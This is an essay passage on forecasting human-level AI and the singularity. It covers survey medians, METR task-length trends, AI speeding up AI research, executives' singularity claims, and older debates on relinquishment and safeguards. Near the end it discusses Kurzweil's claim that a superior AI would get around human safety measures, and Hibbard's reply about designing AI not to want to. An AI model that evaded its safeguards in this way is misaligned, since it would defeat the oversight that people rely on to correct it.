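| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 2061 | 32 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 | 31 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 | 18 |
| 2025 | Participants in a survey on AI progress | 2030 | 1 |
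| Early 2026 | Metaculus users | 2033 | 4 |

From 2012 on, each date is the point by which respondents gave human-level AI, or something close to it, a 50% chance of arriving. The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 are the most comparable, because their questions were similar and their respondents had all published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, which ran them, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. This is more demanding than human-level AI, which only has to match people. Respondents also had to assume that nothing would disrupt scientific progress.

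The last two rows come from people with a special interest in forecasting AI. The gap between 18 years and 1 year therefore exaggerates how much opinion has changed, because the kind of people answering also changed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the 2030 median, for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The Metaculus date is from Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, and uses Metaculus's own definition of "general AI".

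Part of the change is real, however. Between 2022 and 2023 the researchers' median came forward by 13 years, after a year in which ChatGPT and its competitors appeared. Kurzweil deserves some credit because experts have moved towards his date while he has hardly changed it. But such a large shift in one year shows that the earlier medians had little evidence behind them, so being close to the newest ones is only modest support for 2029.

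A median also doesn't show how likely people thought an early date was. In 2023, researchers as a group gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. Most of them disagreed with Kurzweil, but their combined forecast implies at least a 10 per cent chance by 2029, the date he predicted.

### How wording changes the answer

The 2023 survey's forecasts for tasks and jobs are inconsistent. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task, was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116, 69 years later.

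The answers may differ because "every task" makes people think of software, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. Whatever the reason, researchers do not seem to have a single date in mind. AI Impacts also asked some people for the year in which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. A headline that reports only 2047 leaves out how much the answer depended on the wording.

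A newer project shows how wording can mislead the people who run a survey. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The institute then reported these predicted shares as probabilities, for example that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

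These are different quantities, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 per cent of the panel to see it as rapid. The correct answer to the question is 23 per cent, although the expert gives rapid progress no chance. The institute accepted the criticism and revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the results.

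*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, since optimists are more likely to enter it. Its figures from LEAP show that a median reveals little about how much experts disagree. When the panel estimated in 2025 how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts said about 81 per cent or more and another quarter said 30 per cent or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the more confident experts were closer to being right, though even they had allowed another fourteen years.

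### Forecasting from trends in ability

Some forecasters now build models instead of asking people to name a date. They often start with METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. They then extend the trend to a level that seems sufficient for human-level work. Some models also allow for faster progress once AI does part of the research.

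Suppose a system can handle tasks that take a person one working day, and that this length keeps doubling every four to seven months. A working month is about 20 working days, and a working year is about 250.

| Task length treated as sufficient | Doublings needed | Time at 4 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 4.3 | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| One working year | 8 | 2.7 years | 4.6 years |

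Starting from the end of 2026, these assumptions give dates between mid-2028 and mid-2031, a range that includes Kurzweil's 2029. The method has an advantage over his hardware forecast because it measures what AI systems do instead of how fast their chips run. But it shares a weakness with his calculation for 2045: the forecaster chooses the threshold by judgement. It is also unclear how well success on tidy software tasks carries over to running a laboratory or a company.

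Asking forecasters frequent questions about the near future could give them the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. In the LEAP wave described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of METR's results as well as dates for human-level AI, so it can score some answers soon.

The first scored results help little in choosing between long-range forecasts. The people whose median was 2030 had also predicted AI progress during 2025. As a group, they were about right on benchmark scores, expected too little growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. Their accuracy on benchmarks is little evidence for their early date, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as those who expected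 it much later.

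## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the pace of improvement should be rising as the systems get better, and AI should be responsible for at least part of that rise. Rapid progress alone would not show this, since human researchers improved computing exponentially for most of a century.

### A single scale for ability

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models eventually reach the top of any single benchmark, which then cannot distinguish the best models from good ones, but a combined scale can span many years. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 154. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. This 20-point rise looks like an acceleration from the usual rise since September 2024,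 which Epoch AI had estimated at about 14 points a year, though given the uncertainty in Gemini's score alone, the rise could be anywhere from about 16 to 22 points.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier, clearer acceleration to April 2024, when the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster than before. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived at roughly the same time. Companies train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to older results on four measures and checked which curve best predicted newer results. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

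That acceleration is poor evidence of feedback, because the models of early 2024 could do very little AI research. People invented a better way of training, which Kurzweil might call a new paradigm, and progress sped up.

Another weakness of the scale is that a twenty-point gain in 2026 may be a larger or smaller improvement than one in 2024. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The essay also warns that when two measures of AI speed up together, they may share a flaw rather than confirm each other.

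### Tasks that take a person a week

METR measures task length in a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Each system's score is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks and gave these estimates.

| Model | Year of release | Task length at 50% success | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
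| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

By November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They fail at about half of the tasks of that length, and may finish much sooner than a person would.

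The length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but there is no evidence in these estimates that the doubling time was still shrinking in 2026, as it should if a feedback loop were strengthening.

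Even if the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would reach a working month in about mid-2027 and a working year in about mid-2028.

Some of the apparent speed-up in AI time horizons between 2023 and early 2025 may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range during those years. Their later growth is more convincing, because outside that range difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time.

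The task lengths are less certain than the trend. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart is therefore a more reliable guide to how fast AI is improving than to whether it can do a week's work.

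The tasks also have clear criteria for success. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some work without such criteria. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this gap from the way companies train these systems, because reinforcement learning needs a reward and nobody can quickly score the choice of a research direction.

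### Paid work and open problems

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

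This is better evidence about useful work than an examination score, and a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to dismiss. But the newest model still falls short on most projects. A freelance project also starts after somebody has decided what is needed and written it down, while most jobs include making that decision and dealing with colleagues in the process.

Mathematics has changed most. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics benchmark, in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 then solved 88 per cent. In October OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on more than 370 open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The open problems had no known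 solutions, so the model could not have learned the answers from its training data.

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made progress on roughly one in eleven, a very high rate for problems that had defeated specialists. But people chose the problems, so the results don't show how well AI can decide which questions are worth asking. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, whereas an equally good idea in biology would still require experiments such as growing cells.

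### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. That share is a bad guide to how much AI speeds up its own development, because researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and make sense of the results. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering about 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

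The gain from faster engineering shrinks at each stage. If engineering takes up half of a researcher's time, speeding it up 1.6 times cuts 100 hours of work to about 81, an overall gain of 1.23 times. The need for computing power reduces the gain further. Better methods also account for only perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a much higher estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had opened internal records to the outside team for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team studied the performance of released and unreleased models, training computation and staffing,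 and interviewed about 15 employees.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that progress on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress had been comparatively slow, so some of its acceleration may have been catching up.

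METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20 per cent without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but it had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Some staff guessed in informal polls that AI had made them twelve times faster, but METR gave those guesses little weight.

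Outsiders can't check the most important part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers can see what a competent outside group concluded but not its reasons.

Anthropic's public account was more cautious than METR's. In an August report, it said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of that report, Anthropic put the figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning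 threshold for automated research. AI companies usually gain from making their systems sound powerful, but a company close to its own safety threshold may prefer to report a lower number.

### Choosing what to try

Research also takes judgement about which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure this judgement separately from programming skill. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them every time. They recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, so it needed about 10 hours of computer time to match what that expert achieved with 23. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

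A shortage of computing could hold back automated researchers, and learning more from each experiment is one way around it. The comparison was also hard for the model, because it used the best human attempt rather than the average. But someone else had set the eight tasks, and each had a result that Jaffe and Sherburn could measure.

AI looks weaker where people have to judge the result. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes TASTE, a different test with a similar name, made up of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had chosen the better proposal in each pair, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77 per cent of the time. The models agreed less often. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, however, the researchers agreed better than chance only after discussing and revising their choices, which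 the models could not do. TASTE is therefore weak evidence that people have better judgement, and METR's failed test designs are a more persuasive example.

### Better methods or larger computers

Kurzweil's forecast depends on hardware getting cheaper, so it matters how much of the recent progress came from hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see figures that outsiders have to guess. He reports that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that public estimates have usually been too high.

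*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Epoch AI puts the doubling time for the price-performance of AI chips at 1.7 years, or a factor of about 1.5 a year. At these rates, better algorithms would multiply what a fixed budget achieves by about 216 over three years, and cheaper chips would multiply it by about 3.4.

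Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers need computers to discover and test better algorithms. It is also hard to separate the gains from algorithms from the gains from computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a method improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that only buys more chips would then seem to have improved its algorithms. Davidson thinks this weakens the case for a feedback loop in software alone, but only slightly, since companies probably measure their progress every few months.

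OpenAI has published another kind of evidence. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers measure success. They take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm and average the results:

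loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is one of those probabilities. A lower loss means better prediction. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is the typical probability of a correct token. The table applies this conversion to the losses in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

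| Stage | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small improvements in AI models' predictions have accompanied enormous gains in ability, although reinforcement learning also contributed. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, the measure of prediction error. Forecasters who extend a smooth curve may therefore predict the loss correctly without knowing what the models will be able to do.

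Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The new rate can't last, because the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, which would require the model to predict every token with certainty.

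Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from work after pretraining, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and its models now divide text into tokens differently. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in perplexity came from better methods.

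### Where people are still needed

When METR finished its review, AI systems at Anthropic were writing code and running experiments for people who chose the goals and judged the results. The systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks independently. If AI development ran without people, a system would decide what to change, train its successor, confirm that the successor was better and hand the work over to it.

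AI assistance can double the pace of research without causing an intelligence explosion. If that assistance stayed at its present level, Anthropic would make two years' worth of its earlier progress every year, but its progress would still be exponential, only at a faster rate. To show feedback, a later study using the same method would have to find a larger speed-up and trace the increase to better AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

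Some observers think full recursive self-improvement is close. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations assume that AI will take over the remaining tasks about as quickly as it did the earlier ones. This is doubtful because the remaining tasks include those that are hardest to score, though TasteVal shows that AI can already exercise at least some research judgement.

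The timing will also depend on the companies' choices. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Developers could keep people in charge even after the machines could improve themselves without human help, though this would slow progress somewhat.

### The route Kurzweil expected

Kurzweil expected the software of intelligence to come from scanning and copying the brain, but the systems of 2026 were built differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large body of data, a process he calls much simpler and less interpretable than ordinary software design. Reinforcement learning then improves the predictor by trial and reward. Kurzweil had considered a similar approach in 2001 but favored copying the brain.

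Kurzweil may still be right that AI will reach human level by the end of 2029, three years away. Evidence from task lengths, freelance work and mathematics makes this far more plausible than most researchers thought when he first named the year. But no system yet does the full range of intellectual work a person can do.

His reasoning has held up less well, because hardware improved more slowly than his curve predicted. A machine with the 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second that he originally allowed for a brain would need about 158 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Companies made up for the slower hardware by spending billions of dollars on chips and running them together, rather than waiting for such a machine to become cheap. Researchers helped by finding algorithms that did more with each calculation.

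Kurzweil argued that when one method of improvement slows, another tends to take over, and this part of his argument has held up surprisingly well. At OpenAI, pretraining barely advanced from 2023 to late 2025 while reinforcement learning drove progress, and then pretraining began to improve again. This fits the pattern he described, but it covers only a few years at one company.

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date and the general importance of cheap computing, but wrong about most of the steps in between. That would be an impressive forecast, but it would lend little support to his 2045 date for the singularity, which he calculated from the hardware curve that failed.

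### Claims that the singularity has begun

Several technology executives said in 2026 that the singularity had already started or was close. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) collects their statements, which all use the word "singularity" but have little else in common.

Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Altman agreed on a podcast in July, adding that he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". As Kahn quotes them, neither man defines the term or gives evidence, and their claims are too vague to test. Both lead companies that need investors to believe in very rapid progress. Both have also said that people will eventually have to merge with computers, and Musk has a stake in that idea through Neuralink.

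Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. He used a definition taken from Vinge, in which AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up. Kahn offers October's mathematics as a possible sign of this, and the description fits that field, where mathematicians expect to need months or even years to understand the proofs that one model produced. It does not yet fit medicine, where trials still take years. Clark's definition is also easier to satisfy because it leaves out the creation of something more intelligent than people, which Vinge considered essential. Clark had reasons to make the claim, since Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and wants governments to take fast progress seriously.

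Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity" and that they had run the company on that basis since. They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but pointed to Stripe's growth. New sign-ups rose 50 per cent in a year, the largest increase in the company's history, and the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled. The typical new customer of 2026 earned 50 per cent more than the typical new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

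These figures come from payment records rather than opinions, and they suggest that AI makes it easier to start a business, but the growth they show is a long way from a singularity. Across the United States, the number of one-person firms has risen by 20 per cent since 2025 while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat, so Stripe's growth partly reflects the kind of customer it attracts. One year of fast growth is also too little to tell whether growth has permanently accelerated or jumped once because a useful tool arrived. Stripe earns money when new businesses take payments, so it has an incentive to describe the trend in exciting terms in a letter to investors.

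Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". He has the same commercial interest as the others, but he at least allows that the main change lies ahead. Like Kurzweil's knee of the curve, his metaphor describes rising progress without indicating how far away the singularity is.

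## Stewart Brand's case for warning early

Brand made his proposal in a chapter of a few pages in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), a book about a clock designed to run for 10,000 years. The computer designer Danny Hillis conceived the clock to make people look further ahead. There, Brand responds to Vinge's idea of the singularity and never mentions Kurzweil. He does not settle on what would cause the turning point. He reports that some people expect it to come from tiny machines that copy themselves, and others from several technologies speeding one another up, while Vinge expects it from machine intelligence that takes over its own progress. This vagueness is a problem when Brand recommends safeguards, because one designed for self-copying machines would do little to control a superintelligence.

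### Haste, division and an assumption

Brand's most original claim is that the prospect of a singularity changes how people behave, even if no singularity happens. People start to speak of the near future in months instead of years and treat anything beyond the imagined horizon as unknowable. "Haste switches from a vice to a virtue", and people praise as decisive what they might once have called reckless.

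He offers no data for this, but others described something similar. Hillis wrote that the future people planned for had shrunk by a year every year of his life. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, said that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. By contrast, Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, recalls that a book about nanotechnology calmed him in the 1980s. He expected its utopia to arrive in due course, so he felt less need to solve problems in the present or to work all night. Haste and calm both involve planning less, but haste seems more likely among people competing to develop the technology first.

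Brand also fears that society will split, and compares it to a traveller falling into a black hole, whom gravity stretches and tears apart. Some people would keep up with each new technology, while others would feel its effects but no longer see where it was going. The world would then make sense only to people near the leading edge, and even they may struggle to understand it, as mathematicians now do with AI's proofs.

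Brand ends the chapter by assuming that people will "somehow dodge it or finesse it", but he gives no reason to believe this. Dodging a singularity would mean preventing it, while finessing it would mean getting through it skilfully, and the two would call for different safeguards. He says that one way to do either is to warn early and begin to build in correctives, but he names none. The best candidate in the book is the clock itself, which might encourage people to plan further ahead but could not restrain a machine.

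Some early readers liked that the chapter did not treat the future as settled. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, recommended the book as an antidote to Moravec's latest one, and argued that many outcomes were possible and none inevitable. But the same review quotes Vinge's main reason for thinking a singularity would be hard to avoid, and Brand has no answer to it. Vinge argued that all advances in automation bring such an advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

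### The complaint from the Extropians, and two Long Now talks

In January 2001 someone on the Extropians' mailing list asked what Brand's book said about the singularity. Anders Sandberg replied that Brand essentially disapproved of it, because it was exactly the kind of planning horizon he disliked. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the event "the Spike", then found a copy of the book and was exasperated. He wrote that Brand "sees a tsunami on the way" but intends to sit it out, and added, "Somehow, I don't think he gets it." Broderick did admire one of the book's illustrations, a 1994 slide made at Hughes Aircraft for discussions of military contracting. It shows a series of technologies, each more powerful and shorter-lived than the last, much like Kurzweil's chain of paradigms.

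The charge of doing nothing about the singularity is unfair, since Brand does recommend action. But Broderick was right that Hillis and Brand describe an event that could make a 10,000-year clock pointless, then keep planning the clock without explaining why.

Vinge offered a possible explanation in a talk to the Long Now Foundation in February 2007. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but said that if it did not happen, planning more than fifty years ahead could have great practical value. He imagined a future in which nobody ever learns to write the necessary software. Large automation projects fail, customers stop wanting faster chips, and Moore's law ends for lack of demand, even though physics would allow further progress. That scenario does not match the strong demand for AI chips in 2026.

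His advice is more convincing than the scenario. He wanted research into longer lives, partly because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to care what happens then. He also wanted to make launches to orbit at least ten times cheaper, as a step towards space settlements that could survive a disaster on Earth. He thought such settlements would probably be important with or without a singularity. Measures like these are easier to justify early because their value doesn't depend on the forecast being right.

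The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling came closest to naming correctives, in a talk to the foundation in June 2004. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he described three ways to slow a runaway technology:

1. Scientists could give their highest honours for restraint instead of dangerous discoveries, with a "Relinquishment Nobel".
2. Commerce could strip science of its prestige by turning scientists into hired hands.
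3. After a new technology had levelled a few cities, governments could impose worldwide surveillance and repress suspect research.

Commerce has since taken over much of AI research, and its money has sped it up. Repression after a disaster would come too late for Brand's purpose. That leaves honouring restraint, which researchers could start doing early, but only if they agreed on what was dangerous. Sterling was unsure how seriously to take the threat. He pointed out that computer networks had accelerated wildly while water networks had not. He thought that if singularities came at all, there would be several, on different schedules. In that case people could improve their safeguards between one and the next.

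### Giving up research or building defences

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had a much more definite proposal. He met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out, and felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger. When Joy took his worries to Hillis, who had started the clock project, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which was a calmer view than Brand's.

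Joy warned that an engineered germ, a tiny robot or an intelligent machine could copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large facilities, but he expected these newer technologies to need little more than knowledge, so small groups could cause mass destruction. He rejected defensive shields. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself.

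He concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which means giving up research whose products are too dangerous. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test, but companies all over the world would be pursuing the new technologies for profit. Inspectors would need access to private laboratories and computer networks, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

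Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and said he often defended him against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nobody could relinquish nanotechnology as a whole, because it was the result of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller. A broad ban would also deprive cancer patients of treatments and drive the work underground, leaving the expertise to the least responsible people.

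Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would agree, for example, not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Engineers could also design each replicator to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He also proposed regulation, surveillance and defensive technology, and later told an Extropy Institute summit that defences must stay "one or more steps ahead" of misuse.

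His test case was the computer virus. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences improved along with the attacks, and he put the damage at less than a thousandth of the benefits of computing. The example is weaker than he thought. Defenders learned from thousands of infections and could usually restore the machines afterwards. With a lethal replicator, the first failure might leave no chance to recover or learn, so a low average level of damage in the past would not be reassuring.

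Max More was harsher about Joy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said enforcing it would create a dystopia. The historian Michael Bess (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity*, made the milder suggestion of postponing human-level AI and radical changes to human bodies until society has had time to adapt. He did not say who would enforce the delay, although he expected competition and profit to create almost irresistible pressure to go faster.

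| | Joy | Kurzweil | Brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to give up | Whole lines of dangerous research | A few specific designs | Not stated |
| What to build | Inspections and a code of ethics | Defensive technology and regulation | Correctives he does not name |
| What has to be true | Nearly everyone complies, and inspectors catch the rest | Defence stays ahead of attack | People can avoid the danger if they hear of it in time |

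Joy and Kurzweil agreed more in practice than in principle. In October 2005 they argued together in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil had recommended this kind of specific limit on specific knowledge, and Joy could support it as a start.

### The danger Kurzweil passed over

Their dispute was mostly about germs and nanomachines. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard (2005) noted that Kurzweil's book describes disasters involving germs and nanomachines in detail, but none involving AI. Kurzweil answered briefly that AI would be part of people's bodies and brains, and so "will reflect our values because it will be us". Hibbard asked which people he meant. He said the rich and powerful would have the technology first, and he expected that without regulation, the differences in intelligence between people would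 become larger than those between people and their pets. Hibbard's prediction is a more concrete version of the split that Brand feared.

Kurzweil also wrote that no purely technical strategy could protect people from a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence would always get around measures designed by a lesser one. If so, his plan to keep defences ahead of attacks fails for the most important of the three technologies. Hibbard answered that engineers could design the greater intelligence not to want to get around the measures, and then use such machines to help detect others with different values. This answer is better than Kurzweil's because it doesn't require people to outwit something cleverer than they are, but it depends on knowing how to give a machine the right values and check that it has them.

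### Collingridge's dilemma

The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos raised a different objection to Joy, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He said people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo.

This is half of a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, customers rely on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary of the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

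Collingridge suggested ways around the dilemma, though people often cite it as a reason for despair. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers have neglected these suggestions. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and keeping several options open. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, he preferred the option with the lowest fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice is wrong. He distrusted projects that are slow to build, come in very large units, need a lot of capital and depend on special infrastructure. The data centres used to train the largest AI models have most of these features. He also warned that competition makes a technology harder to correct, since rivals try to perfect the same approach and stop looking for others.

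The law professor Edward Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared the dilemma with some forty years of experience and found it real but not disabling. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way, so regulators can know what a new engine's exhaust will do without understanding the engine. In other cases, such as civil aviation, nobody can calculate the risk of a rare disaster exactly, but engineers build in several layers of protection. This works because a limited number of competent organisations control the systems and almost everyone agrees that strict safety is necessary.

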